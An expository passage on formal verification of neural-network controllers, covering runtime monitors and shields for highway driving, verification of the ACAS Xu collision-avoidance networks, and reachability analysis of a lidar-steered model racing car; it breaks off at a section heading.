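In the earlier worked example, the ego car travels at 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at 20. The formula allows the ego car to brake if the gap is more than 55 metres, hold its speed if the gap is more than 85 metres, and accelerate if the gap is more than 120 metres.

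### Overriding a decision or choosing the next best

The simplest use of the formula is in a monitor with a fallback. The monitor checks each decision against the formula before the car carries it out, and if the decision fails the check, the car brakes instead.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) builds such monitors automatically, down to machine code. Proofs in dL concern exact real numbers, but processors round, so a test that fails in exact arithmetic could pass on the processor. VeriPhy's code therefore calculates with intervals that contain the exact values, and it can use the fallback when an interval is too wide to settle the test. Proofs in three theorem provers connect the original theorem to the finished program, which the team ran on a small robot. Users must still trust the provers, their arithmetic programs, a short parser, and the barrier that keeps the unverified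 controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. Prebet and colleagues used a Python version of the monitor without this chain of proofs, so a programming mistake in it could go unnoticed.

This kind of monitor discards more of the network's output than it has to. Suppose the gap is 100 metres and the network ranks accelerating first and keeping the same speed second. The monitor rejects the acceleration and brakes, although keeping the same speed would have been safe. Justified Speculative Control, a form of shield, checks all the actions and takes the allowed one that the network ranks highest, so the car would keep its speed. At 70 metres, both methods would brake.

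The shield can also operate during training, which speeds up learning. Platzer (2019) explains in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that the formula identifies an unsafe action as soon as the network proposes it. Otherwise, the training algorithm must work out which of a long sequence of actions caused a crash.

The original Justified Speculative Control intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model describes. The highway simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been switched off most of the time. Prebet and colleagues loosened the condition so that the shield works whenever the current state lies in the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

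### Proving the network safe before it drives

Some systems have no obvious fallback, and a network that needs constant correction is a poor driver even if the corrections work. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE that uses the ModelPlex formula before deployment. It asks whether the network's decision satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant. If g(p) is the velocity that a network chooses for the toy car at position p, the claim to prove is

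for all p: if p > 0, then p + T·g(p) > 0

With T = 2, a network that always chooses −1 metre per second fails, because from p = 1.5 the car could reach −0.5. A network that chooses −p/4 passes, because p − 2·(p/4) = p/2 is still positive.

The claim concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, but it is enough to show that the car stays safe for unlimited time. The dL proof guarantees that if a decision satisfies the formula, the car will still be in the invariant when the network makes its next decision. Teuber and colleagues proved that this reasoning holds in general by representing the network as a hybrid program that computes the same outputs.

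The method avoids the errors that build up when tools analyze the network and the car's motion together and approximate the reachable set. According to Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, these errors limit such tools' guarantees in practice to a few seconds.

### Why ordinary network verifiers are not enough

Most network verifiers work on networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the outputs are linear functions of the inputs. These verifiers use this structure, but they accept only linear conditions. The toy car's condition is linear because T is a fixed number, but the highway condition isn't, because stopping distances contain the squares of the speeds. The highway condition also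 combines its cases with "and" and "or" in ways that the verifiers' standard input format doesn't allow.

In principle, the decision algorithm for real arithmetic could settle the question. But encoding the whole network adds variables for its neurons, and the algorithm slows down so quickly with each new variable that it is practical only for tiny networks.

Teuber and colleagues' tool NCubeV instead relies mostly on an ordinary verifier. It first replaces each curved boundary with straight pieces above and below it. For example, for speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, the line 50v − 600 lies above v² by at most 25, which is an error of at most 2.5 metres in the stopping distance v²/10. Using two pieces instead of one reduces the largest error to about 0.6 metres. NCubeV then divides the input space so that each part gives a question in the standard format, and passes these questions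 to the verifier.

The verifier may now report violations that exist only because of the straight pieces, so NCubeV checks each reported region against the original polynomial condition. This is feasible because the network is linear within the region and only its inputs remain as variables. The check makes the method complete as well as sound, meaning that it finds a violation if one exists and otherwise proves that there is none.

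The worst-case computing time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons and was designed to avoid collisions between aircraft. NCubeV needed between 47 and 300 seconds for a simpler car-following task in which the lead car drives at constant speed.

### The first network

Before verifying anything, Prebet and colleagues found that the challenge's networks did not use the actions defined in the written specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's default set-up, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed to match the target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The dL theorem does not cover this behaviour, so the team trained a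 new network whose actions set the acceleration directly.

NCubeV checked this network for the case of one car ahead. It took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of states in which the network chooses an action that the formula forbids. A forbidden action doesn't always lead to a crash, since the car ahead may never brake. The team therefore ran the simulator from states in these regions. They found 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking could have avoided, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. These counts don't measure how often the network crashes in ordinary driving, because every run began in one of these regions.

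The team compared the network with its protected versions on 1,000 starting states sampled from within the invariant. They made the lead car brake hard and limited the ego car to the weaker guaranteed braking rate b.

| Controller, with a braking lead car | Average reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.44 ± 1.27 | 99.6% |
| Network with monitor and fallback | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 0% |
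| Network with shield | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 0% |

The reward is the simulator's score for good driving. In default traffic the unprotected network earned 17.63 ± 0.21, and Prebet and colleagues report that the shield matched the best reward in both kinds of traffic. So protection did not measurably lower the reward when the network drove well, and it tripled the reward when the network would have crashed. The shielded car kept its speed in 6.3% of time steps and the monitored car never did, though this did not affect their rewards with a braking lead car.

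The network had little chance to learn to brake in time. The simulator controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which physicists developed to study traffic jams, and these cars seldom brake hard. Training also gave the ego car full braking power every time, although the specification allows for less. The sampled starting positions covered only a small part of the states from which the car can avoid a crash.

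### The second network

For their second attempt, Prebet and colleagues included more dangerous situations in the training. In each control round, every other car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop, and 80% of the starting states lay in the invariant. They simplified the task by fixing the ego car's braking rate at 5 metres per second squared, and shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier.

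This network drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, with an average reward of 16.08 ± 0.07. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road miles then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of runs would end in a crash.

Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions. Simulations started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 when the lead car braked. This is compatible with the statistical claim, which holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as the test runs, whereas NCubeV searched the whole invariant.

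The second verification included up to three further cars, each assumed to be faster than the car behind it, and used a different braking rate, so the figures don't show that the second network was worse than the first. Neither network met the specification, so there is no proof that either can drive without a monitor or shield.

### Crashes that depend on the time step

Some crashes with the second network driving seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 with a braking lead car, the ego car started within the invariant but crashed even when the team made it brake as hard as it could.

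The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which computes motion in short steps and treats the rates of change as constant during each step. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the simulator uses steps of a tenth of a second and moves the car through each step at its starting speed, the car stops after 91.5 metres instead of 90. A lead car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking equally hard stops after 41 metres instead of 40. With a car length of 5 metres, the gap needed rises from 55 to 55.5 metres, so a car that starts with a gap of 55.2 metres crashes in the simulator but not in the model. With a hundred steps per second, the gap needed is 55.05 metres and the crash disappears.

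When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, these crashes disappeared too, but almost all the crashes the network had caused remained. A monitor could not have prevented the spurious crashes, because its fallback is to brake. A proof about continuous motion therefore doesn't quite guarantee a crash-free simulation, even with the monitor running.

### Is the model wrong, or the simulator?

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty, and they ask whether this was justified. They could have kept the network's original actions and built a different model in KeYmaera X. They changed the actions instead because the written specification supported their model, but many projects have no such specification.

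The answer depends on the mismatch. The simulator is at fault for the spurious crashes, because real cars don't move in steps of a tenth of a second. Rare emergency stops may be quite realistic, and the problem there is that training rewards good average performance while the theorem covers the worst case. For the "brake" action, a car that tracks a target speed is a reasonable design but would need its own proof. Comparing the model with the simulator can't establish whether either one describes a real car.

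Mitsch proposes using the formula to look for such differences during operation. A numerical version of the formula gives the safety margin of each decision. If the margins on the road differ from those in training, the car may be in conditions that training did not cover. When engineers have several candidate models, at least one of which is right, they can use a shield described by Platzer that allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. The system can then choose safe actions for which the models predict different outcomes, and discard the models that turn out wrong.

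### Shields that adapt to what the system learns

A list of candidate models helps little when the unknown is a quantity such as braking strength, which can take any value in a range. A shield can assume the worst value, but the system may then be too cautious to do its job. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built shields that start with cautious bounds on the unknown quantities and tighten them as measurements come in.

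One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound θ₁ on θ and an upper bound φ₂ on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can brake at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₂. If B is 1 metre per second squared, θ₁ is 0.6 and φ₂ is 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.5 metres per second squared, and a train at 20 metres per second needs up to 400 metres to stop. If measurements later raise θ₁ to 0.9 and lower φ₂ to 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to about 235 metres. The shield can then let the train run fast for longer before braking.

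The bounds remain symbols, like the constants in the highway proof, so this proof covers whatever values they take during the journey. It must also show that tightening the bounds never makes a safe state unsafe.

Measurements contain random errors, so any bound computed from them has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a limit on the total chance of a wrong bound, called the safety budget, and each update uses part of it. If one reading has a standard error of 0.1 and the permitted chance of failure is one in a hundred million, the shield must add a margin of 0.56 to the reading. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the margin to 0.11.

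Averaging helps less when the unknown varies from place to place, as the slope of a railway track does. Older readings come from further back along the track, so the shield must allow for how much the slope may have changed since. A separate learned component decides which readings to combine and how much of the budget to use. It isn't given the measured values, because it could then pick the most favourable readings, which would make the calculated chance of error invalid. For a similar reason, the shield never uses the same reading in two control cycles.

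Feng and colleagues proved that if the system starts safely and its surroundings fit the specification, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most the safety budget, however long it runs. Once the budget runs out, the system keeps using the last bounds.

They tested the method in simulation on four tasks, one of them under two sets of conditions. The fixed shield in the comparison uses the same safety proof but never updates its bounds.

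| Task | Reward without shield | Crashes in training without shield | Reward with fixed shield | Reward with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going back and forth over a hill | 8.3 | 110.7 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varying tracks, irregular slope and low noise | 10.0 | 102.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varying tracks, smoother slope and high noise | 9.5 | 94.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 325.7 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
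| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. No agent crashed with either kind of shield, during training or afterwards. Without a shield, agents crashed after training in every case except the train on irregular slopes. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed one, and almost all of it on the aircraft task.

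The robot's task is the clearest example of a safety claim holding while the mission fails. The robot must cross a river by a bridge, but it doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. The fixed shield kept the robot out of the water, but the robot never learned to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

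Shielding took less than 15% of the training time. The specifications for the four tasks produced 32 statements to prove, of which 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced user of KeYmaera X could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

The safety budget covers only the kinds of error that the specification describes. In the example of the train on a track of unknown slope, the shield assumes that the sensor's errors are independent, average to zero and have a known spread, and that the slope changes by no more than a fixed amount per metre. If the sensor always underestimates the downhill pull by the same amount, averaging more readings does not remove the error, and the train may run past its stopping point.

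## Aircraft collision avoidance: the network alone and the network in flight

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration has led development of a successor, ACAS X, whose version for unmanned aircraft is called ACAS Xu. Researchers proposed neural networks for both, and the ACAS Xu networks became a standard test case for network verification. Some analyses cover only the advice a network gives for certain inputs. Others cover the closed loop, in which the aircraft follows the advice for a minute or more, and found collisions that checks of the advice alone had missed.

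### From a table to a network

ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It gives the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, advisories such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not descend". ACAS Xu advises weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. If the pilot does not need to act, the advisory is "clear of conflict".

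ACAS X chooses advisories from a table of scores computed by optimisation, not from rules written by its designers. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, since pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them. An optimisation program then computes the expected total penalty for every advisory in every state and stores the results in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the best score. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines a version that combines two tables, one with about 700,000 points and one with 38 million.

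The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017), researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce its scores, and these need less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values) determine which network is used. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

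### Proving which advisories are safe

Before anyone verified the networks, Jeannin and colleagues studied the ACAS X table. It was too large to analyse directly as part of a hybrid system, so they worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near collision. They then compared these regions with the table.

Suppose the ownship is flying level and receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. In the slowest compliant climb, the ownship reaches 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds. From then on, it is 25t − 39 feet above its starting altitude t seconds after the advisory. Any other compliant climb is at least as high at every moment. If a level intruder approaches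 head-on at the same altitude, the ownship must be more than 100 feet above it before they are within 500 feet horizontally. Climbing 100 feet takes 5.6 seconds, so at a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second the aircraft must be at least about 6,050 feet apart when the advisory comes.

For a level intruder at horizontal distance r and relative height h, with closing speed c, the condition is

for all t ≥ 0: |r − ct| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100

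where H(t) is the height gained in the slowest climb. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved in dL that if every new advisory satisfies the general version of this condition, no near collision ever occurs. As in the highway proof, the climb rates and accelerations remain symbols.

The team also modelled pilots who take up to five seconds to respond and may climb or descend during that delay with an acceleration of up to a third of gravity. In the worst case, the ownship in the example first dives and then needs about 30 seconds, instead of 5.6, to get 100 feet above its starting height.

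A program can't test "for all t" at millions of table points, so Jeannin and colleagues derived equivalent formulas without the quantifier and proved the equivalence in KeYmaera. Comparing the table with these formulas showed that parts of it were safe, but also found entries where following the advisory could lead to a near collision. The team reported these entries to the developers. Such an entry isn't always dangerous, because the condition requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. The 2016 work therefore added regions for advisories that are safe if a suitable correction follows. All of these results assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

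### Checking what a network outputs

Katz and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks without modelling flight at all. They checked ten properties, each of which limits the scores for a range of inputs. One is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict". Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading, both in radians relative to the ownship's heading, and v and u the speeds of ownship and intruder in feet per second. If y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₂ to y₅ are the other scores, the property is

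∀ρ, θ, ψ, v, u: (1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and v ≥ 980 and u ≥ 960) → (y₂ < y₁ or y₃ < y₁ or y₄ < y₁ or y₅ < y₁)

Their tool, Reluplex, searches this range for a counterexample, which is an input that makes y₁ the lowest score. If the search rules out every input in the range, the property holds.

The ReLU neurons make the network hard to verify. A neuron with weighted sum x and output y satisfies either "x ≥ 0 and y = x" or "x ≤ 0 and y = 0". Once the case is fixed for every neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve them. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to try.

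Reluplex avoids most of these splits by letting neurons be temporarily inconsistent, meaning that a neuron's output doesn't match its weighted sum. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two neurons, whose outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to the network's output, and we want to know whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, then raises the network's output to 0.5 by raising the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's weighted sum is still zero, so Reluplex fixes the mismatch by raising the sum, and therefore x, to 0.5. The second neuron's sum is then −0.5 and its output is 0. Both neurons are now consistent, so Reluplex has found the answer x = 0.5 without splitting.

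On the real networks, Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tracks upper and lower bounds, so it doesn't need to split a neuron whose bounds show that its sum can't be negative. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often determined the case for all the others.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
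| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, slower and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held for all | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder far away and flying in the opposite direction: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 50 hours |
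| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed | 11 hours |

Each of the other three properties was tested on one network and held. Katz and colleagues considered the 35 failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which simulations had also shown. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed and only monitors the rounding error, so its results are not fully guaranteed.

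### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backward from collisions to find out whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent them. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an ownship that carries out each turn at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Bak and Tran divided all collision states into 1,267,200 small sets by position, speed, heading, last advisory and whether the aircraft stay at the same altitude. For each set, their algorithm runs the equations of motion backwards by one second to find the states that could have led there. It keeps only the states for which the networks output the advisory assumed in the backward step. The algorithm repeats this until no states are left or it reaches one where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the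 system's range. In the second case, it has found a path from a permitted starting state to a collision.

The algorithm rounds each state to a grid before it enters the network, so there are only finitely many inputs to test. The algorithm only has to run the network, so the network's size and type hardly matter. Rounding alone might cause a collision found this way, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks and refined the grid if the collision disappeared.

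On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one of them, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the angle to it jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input is the likely cause.

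The rounded system was safe when the ownship's speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. The proof doesn't apply to networks without rounding. It also checks for collisions only at whole seconds, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks.

Random simulation would have missed many of the collisions. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. In 150 million simulated encounters, they found no collisions with the ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

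### An encounter that the checks did not cover

In another of Bak and Tran's collisions, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The intruder is 61,462 feet away, behind the ownship and somewhat to its left, and flies at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. If neither turned, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and come no closer than about 4,260 feet.

The advisory is "clear of conflict" for seven seconds. When the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart, it changes to a weak right turn, towards the side on which the intruder would have passed. The networks continue to advise right turns until the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees. After 61 seconds the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

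Three of the 45 networks produce the advisories in this encounter, and all three had passed the check for an intruder straight ahead. None of the ten properties covers any state in the encounter. The closest one requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, and Reluplex proved it for the same network that outputs the first right turn. The distance, direction and speeds at the time of that output are within the property's range, but the property applies only to intruders flying within 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the ownship's. This intruder's heading differs from the ownship's by 17 degrees.

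More properties would help only if someone knew the right advisory for each state. A 1.5-degree turn at a distance of ten miles isn't an error in itself, since later advisories could undo it. The collision results from nearly a minute of such turns, and a property of single outputs can rule out that sequence only if it is derived from an analysis of how the aircraft move.

### A property taken from the proof

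Teuber and colleagues obtained such a property from Jeannin and colleagues' theorem for pilots who respond at once. The property is that whenever the aircraft are in the safe region of the previous advisory, they are also in the safe region of the network's next advisory. They checked networks that advise climbs and descents, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, using VerSAILLE, their method for proving that a network obeys a control envelope. They considered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship and 6 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, and left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

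The result depended on the previous advisory. After "do not climb" and "do not descend", the networks' advisories were safe for unlimited time, and the proofs took 21 and 17 minutes respectively. After each of the six advisories to climb or descend at a given rate, the networks violated the property. For each of these cases, listing all the violations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions.

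Later advisories might still prevent a collision in some of these regions, but not in all. In one encounter, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then tells it to descend at the same rate. Six seconds later, there is a near collision that the ownship could have avoided. The two positive results also cover only level intruders. When Teuber and colleagues searched some of the cases with climbing or descending intruders, they found violations after "do not climb" and "do not descend" too.

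### Network verifiers since Reluplex

The ACAS Xu networks are now among the smaller test cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems, on which seven tools competed. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. The time limits for a set of problems may total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex needed 110 hours for one property. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing.

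The tool α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of immediately splitting the neuron into cases. For example, if a ReLU neuron's weighted sum x lies between −1 and 3, its output is never above ¾(x + 1). The tool combines these lines to bound the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller parts and computes new bounds for tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

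The claims about the larger networks are narrower than those about ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, while the image classifier's property concerns whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture can change its classification.

Verifiers of this type can also check properties of the closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, combine the controller and the equations of motion into one function from the current state to the next. They add a function V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and use the tool to check that V decreases at every step. If it does throughout a region that the system can't leave, the system approaches its target from anywhere in that region. Someone must first find a suitable V, often by training another network.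 The competition includes a set of these problems for a model of a small drone moving in two dimensions, with a network of 275 parameters.

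## A racing car: computing every state it can reach

Bak and Tran searched backwards from collisions between aircraft. Forward reachability analysis instead computes the reachable set from the states in which a system may start. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a model racing car. A neural network steers the car through a hallway using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The team also drove the car in a real hallway, which lets readers compare the proofs with the car's actual crashes.

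### From one control period to the next

The analysis repeats a short cycle. It begins with a set that encloses the starting states and works out every sensor reading the car could get from a state in this set. It passes these readings through the network to find every command the network could give. It then follows the differential equations for one control period, for all these states and commands. The result encloses every state the car could be in at the next reading, and it becomes the starting set for the next cycle. The tool also has to enclose the motion between readings, because the car could clip a corner between two of them.

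The simplest shape for these enclosing sets is a box, which gives each variable an interval.

### Two steps by hand

Suppose a car is braking before a bend. Its position p is between 0 and 1 metre, and its speed v is between 18 and 20 metres per second. A simple controller stands in for the network. Once a second it reads the speed and sets the braking rate u to a quarter of that number, so at 20 metres per second the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

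In the first second, u lies between 4.5 and 5. The new speed is v − u, which by interval arithmetic lies between 18 − 5 = 13 and 20 − 4.5 = 15.5. The car travels v − u/2 metres, which is between 15.5 and 17.75.

No car slows to 13 metres per second, because that would require a car travelling at 18 to brake as hard as one travelling at 20. The new speed is ¾v, which is between 13.5 and 15. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it treats u and v as unrelated.

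The second step starts from the overestimate, so u lies between 3.25 and 3.875. The speed after the step lies between 13 − 3.875 = 9.125 and 15.5 − 3.25 = 12.25.

| | True speed | Speed by intervals | True position | Position by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 to 20 | 18 to 20 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After 1 second | 13.5 to 15 | 13 to 15.5 | 15.75 to 18.5 | 15.5 to 18.75 |
| After 2 seconds | 10.13 to 11.25 | 9.13 to 12.25 | 27.56 to 31.63 | 26.56 to 32.63 |

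The true range of speeds shrinks by a quarter every second, while the computed range grows by a quarter. The car always meets a requirement to slow to 12 metres per second within two seconds, but the computed intervals are too wide to prove that it does. After ten seconds, the true speed is at most 1.13 metres per second, while the computed interval runs from −8.2 to 10.4.

One remedy is to split the starting set. Separate calculations for starting speeds of 18 to 19 and 19 to 20 give upper limits of 11.19 and 11.75 after two seconds, which proves the claim. But the number of calculations grows quickly, since halving the range of each of four variables already makes 16 pieces.

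### Taylor models

A Taylor model tracks how the variables depend on each other. It consists of a polynomial and an error interval, as Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*. The polynomial is usually a function of the starting state. If the car's starting speed is 19 + x, with x between −1 and 1, its braking rate is 4.75 + 0.25x. Its speed is 14.25 + 0.75x after one second and 10.6875 + 0.5625x after two. Because the same x appears in the speed and the braking rate, the x terms combine when one is subtracted from the other, and the final range is exactly 10.125 to 11.25.

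The error interval covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. Air resistance, for example, depends on v² = 361 + 38x + x². A linear Taylor model keeps 361 + 38x and replaces x² with the interval from 0 to 1. When a tool multiplies two Taylor models, it scales each error interval by the range of the other polynomial, so errors can still grow over a long calculation. Shrink wrapping absorbs a large error interval into a slightly enlarged polynomial part, which later steps can track.

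For differential equations, a tool can use Picard iteration, which Shen and Chou (2026) describe in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*. The tool puts a rough guess at the solution into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates, which gives a better guess. After a few rounds, it adds a trial error interval and repeats the calculation. If the resulting error fits inside the trial interval, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger interval.

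### Turning the network into a hybrid system

Verisig, a tool by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), lets engineers analyse the network with the same methods as the car. It works for neurons with a smooth S-shaped output, such as the sigmoid s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Verifiers for ReLU networks instead split neurons into cases.

The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation s′ = s(1 − s). For a neuron with weighted sum x, Verisig introduces an artificial time t and the function g(t) = s(tx), which satisfies

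g(0) = ½, g′ = x·g·(1 − g)

At t = 1, g equals s(x), the neuron's output, so a tool can find the output by solving a differential equation for one unit of time. Two rounds of Picard iteration from g = ½ give ½ + xt/4 − x³t³/48. For x = 1 and t = 1 this is 0.729, and the true value is 0.731.

The network becomes a hybrid system with one mode per layer. In each mode, that layer's neurons follow their equations for one unit of artificial time. The jump to the next mode computes the next layer's weighted sums and resets the clock to zero and every neuron to ½. After the last layer, the output becomes the steering command, and the car's own equations run for one control period. Flow*, an existing tool that uses Taylor models, can then analyse the network and the car as one hybrid system.

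The method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of layers. Ivanov and colleagues compared the method with one that replaces each sigmoid with straight line segments. That alternative was faster on small networks, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

### The car and its lidar

The racing car's state consists of its position (x, y), speed v and heading θ. The throttle is constant, and the network chooses the steering angle δ ten times a second. The equations are

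x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45, v′ = 1.633·(2.4 − v)

The last equation brings the car towards its top speed of 2.4 metres per second.

The lidar also needs a model. If a wall is d metres away, the lidar reads d/cos φ along a ray at an angle φ from the perpendicular. With the wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a perpendicular ray by 0.15 millimetres, but can change the reading at 75 degrees from 3.86 to 4.13 metres. A small uncertainty in the heading can therefore cause a large uncertainty in the network's input. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls depending on where in the set the car is, and the analysis must follow each possibility separately.

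The computation required grows exponentially with the number of rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks in the study received only 21, 41 or 61. The formula depends on the hallway having straight walls, and there is no comparable formula for camera images.

### What Verisig could prove

The networks had two hidden layers with 64 or 128 neurons each. Ivanov and colleagues trained them with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3. The reward penalised large steering angles outside the turns, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify.

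The safety claim was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range, never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall during seven seconds, which is long enough for one right turn. The team split the range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and used pieces of 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres when the analysis was too imprecise.

| Training | Rays | Neurons per layer | Networks | Result | Average time per piece |
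|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 21 | 64 | 3 | 2 proved safe | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG | 21 | 128 | 3 | none finished | – |
| TD3 | 21 | 64 | 3 | 3 proved safe | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 21 | 128 | 3 | 2 proved safe, tool crashed on the third | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| TD3 | 41 | 64 | 1 | 98 of 100 pieces finished | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 41 | 128 | 1 | not finished | – |
| TD3 | 61 | 64 or 128 | 2 | none finished | – |

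The two DDPG proofs needed 100 pieces each and about 115 hours of computing per network, which the team could spread over an 80-core machine. Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of that time. The rest was spent on the car and especially the lidar, so a faster network verifier alone would have helped little.

### What happened in the hallway

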